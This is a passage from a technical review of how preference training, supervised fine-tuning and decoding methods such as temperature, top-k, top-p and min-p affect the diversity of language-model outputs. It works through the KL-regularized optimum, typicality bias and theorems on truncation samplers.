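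Murthy and colleagues also tried some of the inference-time changes missing from the Olmo study. They raised the temperature as high as 2.0, told the models to answer as people with particular backgrounds, and placed unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question. On the colour test, changing the prompt increased diversity more than raising the temperature did, and the unrelated and scrambled sentences increased it more than the personal backgrounds did. No model reached the human level on colours under any condition. This gives some support to Karouzos and colleagues' pessimism about inference-time changes, though only for models with 7 billion weights and a narrow range of methods. None of the prompts asked a model to give several answers at once or to estimate how common each answer would be among people.

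## What does preference training do to the probabilities?

Preference training optimizes an explicit mathematical objective, so under ideal conditions we can calculate how it changes the probability of every answer, including answers too rare to appear in any sample.

### The ideal result

RLHF adjusts a model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started from, called the reference model. In practice the reference model has usually been through SFT, but the simplest version of the theory treats it as the base model. If the reference model gives an answer y the probability p(y) and the new model gives it q(y), the usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

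KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two models agree on every answer. It grows when the new model favours answers to which the reference model gave little probability. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for this divergence,

Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible q, write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and combine the two sums:

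−β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product p(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because its values do not generally add up to one. Dividing it by its total over all answers, Z, gives a distribution p*:

p*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β ln Z − β KL(q‖p*). The first term is the same for every q, and the KL penalty is zero only when q equals p*. The optimum is therefore p*, the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. The same identity appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

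When we compare two answers, Z cancels out:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [p(a)/p(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

A modest difference in reward can thus become a huge difference in probability. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that raters prefer a to b are exp(r(a) − r(b)). If 80% of raters prefer a, the odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises these odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues, who use this example, calculate that a model starting with equal probabilities would end up giving the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the same model would give the majority's choice 98% of the time even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

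### A preference for familiar text

The calculation so far would leave equally good answers in their original proportions, provided that raters rewarded them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do not, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

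r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p(y)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, p(y) is its probability under the base model, which stands in for its familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, training then raises every base probability to the power γ and rescales the results, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely.

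Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. For each answer they computed the average log-probability per token under a base model, then fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to see how well the difference predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When an answer's log-probability advantage rose by one standard deviation, its odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%. A second regression on all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for differences in correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

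Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other qualities that make them helpful. A clearer or better organised answer may also be more probable under a base model, in which case part of α reflects real quality. Length could also contribute to α if raters prefer longer answers and longer answers have higher average probabilities per token.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The lowest figure could be due to chance, but most are well above 50%. These results show that preferred answers tend to be more typical. They are weaker evidence that raters prefer typicality for its own sake, because the comparisons did not control for correctness and one dataset used judgments from GPT-4 rather than people.

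### Four equally good jokes

Suppose a base model produces only four jokes about coffee, all equally good, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7. Raising each probability to the power 6.7 and rescaling gives the trained model's probabilities, which are about 0.87, 0.13, 0.008 and 0.0001. The effective number of jokes falls from 3.6 to 1.5. For a 95% chance of getting the rarest joke, a user would need 29 attempts with the base model and about 37,000 with the trained model.

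But 6.7 is probably far too high for real jokes, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, the total is 20 times the average, so the matching α is 0.57/20, or about 0.03. The next table shows how much this matters.

| | Base model | 20 tokens, β = 0.1 (γ ≈ 1.3) | 20 tokens, β = 0.01 (γ ≈ 3.9) | α inserted directly, β = 0.1 (γ = 6.7) |
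|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | 44% | 71% | 87% |
| Joke B | 30% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Joke C | 20% | 18% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Joke D | 10% | 7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

At β = 0.1, the corrected figures are too small to call a collapse. But these jokes are also very close in familiarity, since a fourfold difference in probability over 20 tokens is only 0.07 per token in average log-probability. Typical pairs in HelpSteer were much further apart. One standard deviation multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42 with Llama. With β at 0.1, training could raise that factor to the tenth power, making a conventional answer about 33 times more likely relative to an equally correct but unusual one. The estimate of α is compatible with a large effect when answers differ in style and a small one when they are all about equally conventional.

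### Undoing the sharpening

In the idealised case, the original distribution is easy to recover. Raise each of the trained model's probabilities to the power 1/γ and rescale:

(p(y)^γ / Z)^(1/γ) = p(y) / Z^(1/γ)

The divisor is the same for every answer, so rescaling cancels it. The four jokes' probabilities return to exactly 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training made three of the jokes rarer but kept all the information about their original proportions.

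The recovery tolerates fairly large errors. Suppose imperfect training left joke D ten times rarer than the formula predicts. At γ = 6.7, the inverse shrinks that tenfold error to a factor of 1.4, so joke D comes back at 7% instead of 10%.

When answers differ in quality, the inverse also weakens the effect of quality. Raising the optimum to the power 1/γ gives

p(y) exp(r_true(y)/(α + β))

before rescaling. With the same values of α and β, the trained model divides differences in true reward by 0.1, while the flattened model divides them by 0.67. Consider a bad joke with a true reward 2 points below the others. Training cuts its odds against a good joke by a factor of nearly 500 million, but after flattening they are only 20 times lower than in the base model. A single exponent therefore restores some of the bad material along with the good. Removing the typicality bias alone would require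 separate knowledge of how good each answer is.

If raters respond to an answer's average familiarity per token, the effective γ is 1 + α/(βL) for an answer of L tokens. Short and long answers then need different exponents, so no single exponent restores the original probabilities when answers vary in length.

### Why temperature is not the inverse

Raising probabilities to the power 1/γ is similar to sampling at a temperature of γ, and identical for one-token answers. The two differ for longer answers because a decoder applies temperature to each next-token distribution separately, while the exponent 1/γ applies to the probabilities of whole answers.

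Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, and only one can follow B, so each answer that begins with A has a probability of 0.06 and the one that begins with B has 0.4. Flattening whole answers with an exponent of 1/2 means taking the square root of each answer's probability and rescaling. The ten A answers then have a combined weight of 10 × √0.06 = 2.45 and the B answer has √0.4 = 0.63, so A's share is about 79%. Sampling at a temperature of 2 instead flattens each token's probabilities separately. A's share is then 55%, from the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ten endings stay equally likely.

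| | Original | Whole answers flattened (exponent 1/2) | Each token flattened (temperature 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers beginning with A | 60% | 79% | 55% |
| The one answer beginning with B | 40% | 21% | 45% |
| Effective number of answers | 7.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 |

Raising the temperature has made the most common answer more common and the output less diverse. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that a higher temperature always increases entropy when a model makes a single choice, such as classifying an image, but warns that this need not hold for language models.

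The difference arises because temperature sampling rescales the probabilities to add up to one at every step. After A, the square roots of the ten endings' probabilities add up to 3.16, and the decoder divides each by that total. After B there is only one ending, so the decoder divides by 1. The divisor depends on the tokens already chosen, so it does not cancel out when answers are compared. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves in general that the two methods agree only if the product of these divisors is the same for every answer.

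The same mismatch occurs when sharpening. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du observe that sharpening whole answers favours tokens with a few likely continuations, while a low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones. In the example, squaring the probabilities of whole answers raises B's share from 40% to 82%. If preference training had done this and a user tried to reverse it by setting the temperature to 2, A's share would rise only from 18% to 32%, compared with the original 60%. No temperature can restore the 60%, because B is now the more likely first token and temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability at a given step. Flattening the probabilities of whole answers with an exponent of 1/2 would restore the original exactly.

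In this case, adjusting the temperature cannot recover the original distribution, even though the model's probabilities still determine it completely. This is one reason a failed temperature experiment is weak evidence that diversity is lost.

Sampling from the flattened distribution of whole answers is difficult in practice because choosing each token would require the probabilities of all possible continuations, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, called ordinary temperature "myopic" because it doesn't account for these continuations, and instead fine-tuned models to approximate whole-answer temperature. Other researchers have designed samplers that don't change the weights, mainly to sharpen the distribution rather than flatten it. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test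 Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), these samplers do not reproduce their intended distribution accurately with a realistic amount of computation.

Slocum and colleagues build whole-answer flattening into preference training. The KL penalty combines an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability widely, with a cross-entropy term, which keeps answers plausible under the reference model. Standard training gives both terms the same weight, β. If the entropy term has twice the weight of the cross-entropy term, the optimum is the usual p* with every whole-answer probability raised to the power 1/2. This preserves the ranking of answers, which ordinary temperature does not guarantee.

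### Two accounts of a narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a better training algorithm would not be enough to prevent collapse, because the optimum itself is usually narrow. When it is, even an algorithm that reaches the optimum perfectly will collapse.

They identify two causes, which both appear in the ratio between two answers' probabilities. When the rewards differ, dividing the difference by a small β and taking the exponential leaves almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. When the rewards are equal, as they are for all correct solutions in RLVR, the exponential term is 1 and the two answers keep their original ratio. A correct solution that was 1,000 times rarer than another stays 1,000 times rarer, even if the penalty is weakened.

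The second case is a collapse only if the reference model was already narrow. With equal rewards and no typicality bias, the four jokes would keep their probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The objective then leaves the diversity among correct answers as it was in the reference model. A fall in diversity among correct answers, like the one Karouzos and colleagues found in the finished Olmo models, therefore needs another explanation, such as SFT, unequal rewards or imperfect training.

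GX-Chen and colleagues also show, through analysis and experiments, that a KL(p‖q) penalty in reinforcement learning can lead to a narrow target distribution. They therefore reject a common explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. Researchers often call KL(q‖p) "mode-seeking" because it lets q ignore some of the answers that p covers, and they expect KL(p‖q) to preserve more variety. In reinforcement learning, however, the choice of divergence also changes the target distribution.

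Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. The increase is the amount needed to make two answers equally likely. With β at 0.1, joke D needs an extra reward of 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.14, to become as likely as joke A. Typicality bias has the opposite effect, because raters with that bias add α ln p(y) to the reward. MARA in effect subtracts β ln p(y) from the reward of good answers, which makes γ zero and equally good answers equally likely. MARA improved both quality and diversity in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments on language models and chemical models.

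Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want the model's answers to match the distribution of human preferences, so that if 70% of people prefer b to a, the model gives b 70% of the time when choosing between the two. Standard RLHF generally fails to do this even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the optimum also depends on the probabilities the reference model gives the answers.

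Suppose the reference model gives answer a 99% of the time and answer b 1% of the time, while 70% of people prefer b. The trained model still gives a about 98% of the time if β is 1, but gives b about 98% of the time if β is 0.1. Either way, it rarely gives the other answer. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority's preference has almost no effect on the model's output.

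They looked for the conditions that produce it by drawing two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from Meta. The reference models very often gave one answer of the pair nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may be responsible, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If so, the imbalance between two answers may exaggerate the imbalance between the opinions they express, because a longer answer can have a tiny probability while thousands of rewordings of it together have a substantial one.

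Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimum proportional to exp(r(y)) and removes the reference model. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is per token) above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Most possible strings are meaningless, and the reference model had kept their probability low. A revised version applies the entropy bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

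Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as more fundamental than the algorithmic causes in earlier work, but the formula γ = 1 + α/β includes both. The 1 is the reference model's influence, which Xiao and colleagues regard as a bias, and α/β is the extra influence that raters add. Someone who wants to recover the base model's variety would remove only α/β, but getting answers in proportion to human preferences would mean removing the 1 as well.

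### Where real training departs from the formula

SFT instead amounts to minimising KL in the other direction, from the example answers to the model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This encourages the model to cover all the examples, but narrow examples give it a narrow target. The usual objective also has no term for the base model's probabilities. In the ideal limit, the model would match the distribution of the examples whatever it started from, and no exponent could recover the base model's preferences. Real SFT stops long before that limit and leaves much of the base model intact, but the theory has no formula for how much.

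Preference training usually starts from an SFT model, so even a perfect inverse of RLHF or DPO would only recover that model. In the Think line of Olmo 3, SFT accounted for nearly all the measured loss of diversity, so undoing the later stages exactly would restore little diversity.

Training also departs from the formula because developers use a limited set of prompts and stop before reaching the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias they describe but does not remove it, since the model is still moving towards a biased target. RLHF learns from answers that the model generates during training, so an answer that never comes up receives no reward or penalty of its own. Its probability changes only because the model uses the same weights for all answers, and that change need not follow the formula. DPO has a similar problem with answers outside its fixed set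 of pairs.

Some reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty at all. As β approaches zero, γ grows without limit and the inverse ceases to exist. Xiao and colleagues show that the optimum then gives only answers with the highest reward, so an answer with 49% support would vanish if the only alternative had 51%. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any division of probability between them is equally good, so their final shares depend on the details of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. However, *SAGE* (2026) reports in its review of RLVR methods that weakening the penalty can help a model reach more solutions, at the risk of unstable training and worse first attempts. The penalty preserves the reference model's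 variety, but it also holds back answers that the reference model rarely gave.

### What the theory implies for recovery

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but it uses the term differently from GX-Chen and colleagues. It shows that every answer with a positive probability in the reference model keeps a positive probability at the optimum, while GX-Chen and colleagues are concerned with how small that probability becomes. If rewards differ by at most 2 points and the penalty weight β is 0.1, training can make an answer up to 485 million times rarer.

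In its ideal form, preference training makes some answers rarer but removes none, and anyone who knew the rewards could reverse the change by multiplying each probability by exp(−r(y)/β) and rescaling. It does not follow that a user can reverse it with the available settings, or that a real assistant's missing answers became rare in this way. Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for several answers and their probabilities, but whether it recovers the base distribution has to be tested experimentally.

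Researchers with the weights of both models could test the formula's prediction directly. They would collect answers of similar quality and length, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and plot the trained model's values against the reference model's. If typicality bias alone had sharpened the distribution, the points for each prompt would lie on a straight line with a slope of γ. A steep line with little scatter would mean that a single exponent could restore the original proportions, while wide scatter would mean that training had changed the answers' relative probabilities in ways no single exponent could undo.

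## Can other decoding settings bring the diversity back?

Flattening the probabilities of whole answers would undo an idealized form of preference training, but ordinary decoders have only a temperature and a truncation rule, which act on one token at a time. Some combination of these two settings might still recover many of the missing answers.

### Raising the temperature

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared human and machine reviews of 742 books. They took ten human reviews of each book from Goodreads, drew ten from each model, and used a classifier to score how positive each review was. The human reviews averaged above 0.95, where 1 is fully positive, for 2.8% of the books. The share was 5.9% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, 44.7% for Vicuna (the same base model after SFT), and 82.1% for Llama 2 Chat (after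 SFT and RLHF).

Temperatures up to 1.5, several top-p values, and a schedule that lowered the temperature from 10 to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens all failed to close the gap. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered its share from 82.1% to 58.1%, still about ten times the base model's.

At a temperature of 1.5 without truncation, only 51% of Llama 2 Chat's reviews counted as valid, compared with 99.8% at a temperature of 1. A user could make up for this by generating twice as many reviews and discarding the invalid ones, but the valid reviews were still far too positive. However, Wu and colleagues counted a review as valid only if its perplexity was 20 or less, which may have excluded unusual but readable reviews along with garbled ones.

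Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why a higher temperature so often disappoints. They use two measures. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, such as human writing, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the output covers. At most positions in a text, grammar and meaning rule out nearly every token, yet softmax gives all of them some probability. For a text of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V, Verine and colleagues prove that

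precision ≤ (number of acceptable texts / V^L) × e^(ZL/T)

where Z is the largest gap between the scores of any two tokens. As the temperature T rises, the last factor shrinks towards 1. What remains is the share of acceptable texts among all possible strings, which is practically zero. Recall has the same limit up to a constant.

The bound is informative only at high temperatures. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tokens are acceptable at each position and Z is 20. For a 20-token text, the bound limits precision to at most 1% at a temperature of 3, but at a temperature of 2 the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit precision at all.

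In a small experiment, Verine and colleagues trained models to write two two-digit numbers followed by the remainder when their product is divided by 97. The two numbers can be anything, but only one remainder is correct. The training data contained too few examples of some first digits, so the models rarely produced them. Raising the temperature made these digits more common, and recall rose at first. But it also made wrong remainders more likely, and recall eventually fell to zero. Ordinary text also mixes free choices with tokens that have to be right, and a single temperature applies to both. On story prompts and programming contests, recall rose little or not at all before it fell.

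Verine and colleagues recommend changing the training instead. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on stories with a loss function that favours coverage. Recall was 12.6%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on human stories with ordinary SFT, and precision stayed at about 81%. The comparison model had no preference training, so the weakness of temperature is not limited to models made less diverse by preference training.

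Raising the temperature can produce the right amount of variety but of the wrong kind. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model's continuations the same entropy as its training data. But the continuations had lower precision than the training data, and a separate language model assigned them lower probabilities.

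### Order and shape

Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied 14 models to find which properties of the models' probabilities cause these failures. They measured validity as the total probability of all valid answers, and diversity, written Div(p), as the effective number of valid answers divided by the actual number.

A next token is valid if at least one valid answer can follow from it. A model is order-calibrated if, at every step, each valid token is at least as probable as each invalid one. Otherwise, at some steps, an invalid token ranks above a valid one. Top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the tokens above some rank and discard the rest, so at those steps they must either discard valid tokens or keep invalid ones.

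A model is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that can follow it. If asked for a random US state, the model should give "New" four times the probability of "Texas", because four states begin with "New". A shape-calibrated model is also order-calibrated, because no valid answer follows an invalid token, so invalid tokens get zero probability. But an order-calibrated model may not be shape-calibrated, since it can rank every valid token above every invalid one and still give nearly all the probability to one valid token.

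Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the next-token probability distribution has the same general shape across a range of tasks. Probability falls by a roughly constant factor from one rank to the next among the top tokens, then falls much more slowly through a long tail. Raising the temperature raises the probability of valid tokens below the first few, but also that of the many invalid tokens in the tail.

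Both definitions compare an assistant with an ideal in which all valid answers are equally likely, not with its base model, which might also fall short of that ideal. A poor result can therefore explain why a decoder has trouble producing variety, but it does not measure how much variety post-training removed.

### Judging a token by what follows it

Nobody can list every valid story, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether a token was valid by forcing a model to use it, letting the model finish the text by always taking the most probable next token, and having a judge model score the result. A token counted as valid if the text scored at least 9 out of 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality.

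In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B model wrote short stories beginning with "In". The table lists some of the tokens the researchers forced it to use next.

| Rank | Forced token | Opening of the story | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | "In 2045" | 10 |
| 201 | Obsidian | "In Obsidian City" | 10 |
| 208 | eeded | "Ineeded to write a story" | 7 |
| 507 | ebriated | "Inebriated by the scent of rain" | 10 |
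| 508 | two Chinese characters | English mixed with Chinese | 5 |
| 23,606 | gone | "In gone, the clock struck thirteen" | 7 |
| 35,007 | Darth | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

A decoder that keeps only the top 200 tokens can never begin a story in Obsidian City, but keeping enough tokens to include "Darth" also allows many bad openings.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues define two measures for a single decoding step. Local precision is the share of kept tokens that are valid, and local recall is the share of valid continuations that the decoder can still reach. They moved the cutoff from the first-ranked token to about the 80,000th. Precision fell sharply near the top of the ranking, while recall was still rising slowly far down it.

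They then extended the test to three consecutive tokens. At each step they took every tenth token from the first 1,000 ranks, which gave 100 choices per step and a million branches, and completed each branch. They repeated this ten times with random prompts and starting points. Even with the best cutoff chosen separately at each point in the tree, precision and recall still conflicted, and the conflict worsened from the first token to the third.

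Part of that worsening could come from the labelling. A token counted as valid if any completed text containing it was valid. A token at the first step had 10,000 completions, any of which could make it valid, while a token at the third step had only one.

Errors by the judge could also make the ranking look more mixed than it is. The judge agreed with human labels on about 81% of 100 texts. If it wrongly rejected one good text in five, a perfectly ordered list of valid tokens would appear to have a precision of 80%. The examples in the table show that some mixing occurs, but the exact curves are less certain. Using the most probable continuation seems to matter less, because drawing ten random continuations for each token gave nearly the same curves.

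Across nine model sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the overall trade-off between precision and recall improved only slightly with size. With a required precision of 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise consistently with size. These averages come from only three prompts and positions per model.

### How small losses compound

An answer stays reachable only if the decoder keeps every one of its tokens, so small losses at each step multiply. Banayeeanzade and colleagues write the precision and recall of whole answers as products over the steps:

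precision = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_d

recall = β₁ × β₂ × … × β_d

Here α_t is the average local precision at step t, and β_t is the average local recall. Both averages cover only the partial answers that have survived to that step.

Their first theorem concerns steps where a decoder can't have high precision without losing some recall. If there are m such steps and the decoder's answers are valid with a probability of at least 1 − δ, then

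recall ≤ (1 − δ)^(−C) × e^(−cm)

where c and C are positive constants that depend on how severe the conflict is. Suppose an answer has 100 of these steps, and at each one, keeping precision at 95% or above means losing at least 10% of the valid continuations. To keep overall validity at 80%, precision can fall below 95% at no more than four steps, because 0.95 to the fifth power is already less than 0.8. The other 96 steps each lose at least a tenth, which leaves at most 0.9^96, or about 0.004%, of the valid answers.

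The theorem assumes that the decoder samples uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Real decoders usually sample according to the model's probabilities, so they can keep many bad tokens and seldom output them. With no truncation and a temperature of 1, every valid answer remains reachable and most of the output may still be valid, but many valid answers are extremely rare.

The second theorem deals with this rarity. It assumes the most favourable order, with all valid tokens at the top of the ranking, and probabilities that fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. It also assumes that the number of valid choices at a given position is always the same. If a decoder that uses only temperature has a validity of at least 1 − ε, then

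Div(p) ≤ e^(−m c(ε))

where m is now the number of positions with more than one valid choice. As ε approaches zero, c(ε) approaches ln 2, so the upper limit on diversity halves with each additional choice. High validity requires a steep fall in probability, to keep the invalid tokens rare, but a steep fall also makes the valid tokens unequal.

A string of random digits has ten valid choices at each position. With a required validity of 95%, the full version of the theorem limits diversity to about 74% for one digit and 5% for ten. Since there are 10 billion possible ten-digit strings, 5% is still an effective number of about 490 million strings. Diversity, as a share of the valid answers, can therefore fall exponentially and still leave more variety than any user could exhaust. The theorem is more worrying when the few choices that matter, such as the subject of a story, each have a steep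 distribution.

Experiments on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct fit the prediction about length. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked the model for strings of two, three and four random digits and calculated the probability of every valid string at each temperature. The trade-off between validity and diversity worsened as the strings got longer. Raising the temperature spread probability to rare strings, but the total probability of invalid output grew faster.

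### When the full list of answers is known

Some questions have a short, complete list of answers, so outputs can be checked against the list without a judge. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state and tested top-k, top-p and min-p over a range of temperatures and cutoffs. They compared these with an oracle, a test decoder given information that ordinary decoders lack. At each step, the oracle was given the number of valid next tokens, but not which ones were valid, and kept that many of the top-ranked tokens.

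The oracle reached 1 on both validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary decoders fell short because they could not detect where the valid tokens ended. A fixed cutoff cannot work well at every step. The names of the states begin with 45 different words, but only four words can follow "New". If each word is one token, keeping 45 tokens throughout would admit 41 wrong ones after "New", and keeping four would exclude most of the states at the start. Once the cutoff is right at every step, a high temperature can even out the probabilities of the valid tokens without admitting any invalid ones.

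This is strong evidence that the states were only out of reach, since the oracle supplied just a number at each step. Few people would have doubted that the model had learned all 50, but the experiment shows that a model can have a complete and correctly ranked set of answers and still produce little variety under every standard decoder.

The results for random digits are less clear. In the main text, Banayeeanzade and colleagues write that the oracle did not immediately reach high diversity on unconstrained digit strings with the same Llama model. In an appendix covering four model families, they write that it often came close to the ideal on that task. It fell clearly short only when the prompt also limited the sum of the digits.

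With a limit on the sum, the valid choices depend on what the model has already written. If three digits may add up to at most 5 and the first is 4, the second can only be 0 or 1. The oracle keeps the top two tokens, so if the model ranks 0 and 3 above 1, every string that begins with 4 followed by 1 becomes unreachable. The model has probably not computed which digits still fit. A base model could easily make the same mistake, so the failure is poor evidence that post-training removed anything.

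### Choosing only the first two tokens

For open-ended prompts, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a more powerful oracle that, for the first two steps, chose only from tokens their judging procedure had labelled valid. The model then continued normally. For the ordinary decoders, they searched a range of temperatures and cutoffs and took the most diverse result with a validity of at least 0.8. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between texts, and also computed Self-BLEU, which is lower when the texts share less wording.

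| Decoder | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle for the first two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Temperature only | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The model produced more varied texts when it continued from two well-chosen tokens than it did with any ordinary decoder. The differences are uncertain because the embedding scores have reported spreads of 0.11 to 0.15. The oracle's wording was also hardly more varied than top-k's.

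The comparison also doesn't separate the oracle's two advantages, which were avoiding invalid tokens and concentrating its randomness at the start, where a different word can change the whole text. If the ordinary decoders applied their settings to every token, as they normally do, a high temperature had many more chances to damage the text. A fairer test would give top-k a high temperature for two tokens and a normal one afterwards. Wu and colleagues' schedule started with a high temperature but kept it high for 50 tokens, and it did not produce enough variety in the book reviews.

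### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became popular as a way to use high temperatures safely. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) argues that a cutoff should depend on how confident the model is. Its example is a sentence about rainbows that stops after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At a temperature of 1, the next word is "light" with a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" with 1.3%. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers "light" to 34.4%. Top-p then admits words such as "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". When a story can continue in many ways, the top token has a lower probability, so min-p keeps more alternatives.

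Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p was more accurate than top-p at high temperatures. On GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of the problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But it solved 35.2% with min-p at a temperature of 0.7, so the higher temperature still roughly halved its accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, min-p scored 24.6% at a temperature of 3 and top-p scored 0.5%. Guessing would score about 25%. These results show that min-p prevents the worst breakdowns, but not that it recovers useful variety.

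Their evidence on diversity is more limited. In a test on GSM8K with 20 settings for each method, min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and variety among correct answers than top-p. They also had people rate sets of three stories from Llama 3 70B. With the more permissive cutoffs at a temperature of 1, the average diversity rating out of 10 was 7.74 for min-p, 7.04 for top-p and 7.66 for sampling without truncation. All 54 participants rated the same three stories for each setting, so each average reflects only those three stories.

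Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original paper had left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of all the ratings collected. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to the table. Schaeffer and colleagues then compared min-p with each of the other two methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures, using the more permissive cutoffs. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 comparisons. After they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better in only 1, on quality at a temperature of 3.

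They also tested nine models on GSM8K, in both base and instruction-trained versions, with 31 temperatures and six cutoffs for each truncation method. When every method had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was no better overall than the others. The sweep measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether min-p improves diversity at a given level of quality.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study in response and maintain that it supports min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's advantages appeared mainly at settings rated lower for both quality and diversity than other available settings. They accept that it may help somewhat at high temperatures. Min-p may therefore benefit someone who has to use a high temperature, but the evidence does not show that it gives more good variety than a well-tuned alternative.

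### Missing from the ranking or missing from the model

Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that no decoder that relies on keeping the top tokens can effectively recover diversity. The experiments on stories support this for the models they tested, allowing for errors by the judge. But the conclusion is about what a model's ranking can separate, and it doesn't show that the alternatives are absent. The same experiments contain evidence that they are present, since the model wrote the story about Obsidian City itself, apart from the forced token. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes a discarded token as unreachable for a model and its decoder together, not for the model alone.

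The mixed rankings resemble the scrambling that janus described as the worst case. But much of the information about which openings lead to good stories was still in the weights, even though the next-token ranking didn't reflect it. The judge was a compressed version of the same Qwen model that wrote the example stories. The ranking placed "eeded" far above "Darth", but when the model could read the finished stories and reason about them, it scored the "Darth" story higher.

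A decoder could use that information by generating many candidates and checking them, though this would take far more computation than a cutoff. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that future decoders should use some signal of validity besides rank. A checker can only select from what the model produces, so the decoder would still need to propose rare openings often enough. The theorem on cutoffs also does not rule out samplers that work with whole answers or decoders that combine an assistant with its base model.

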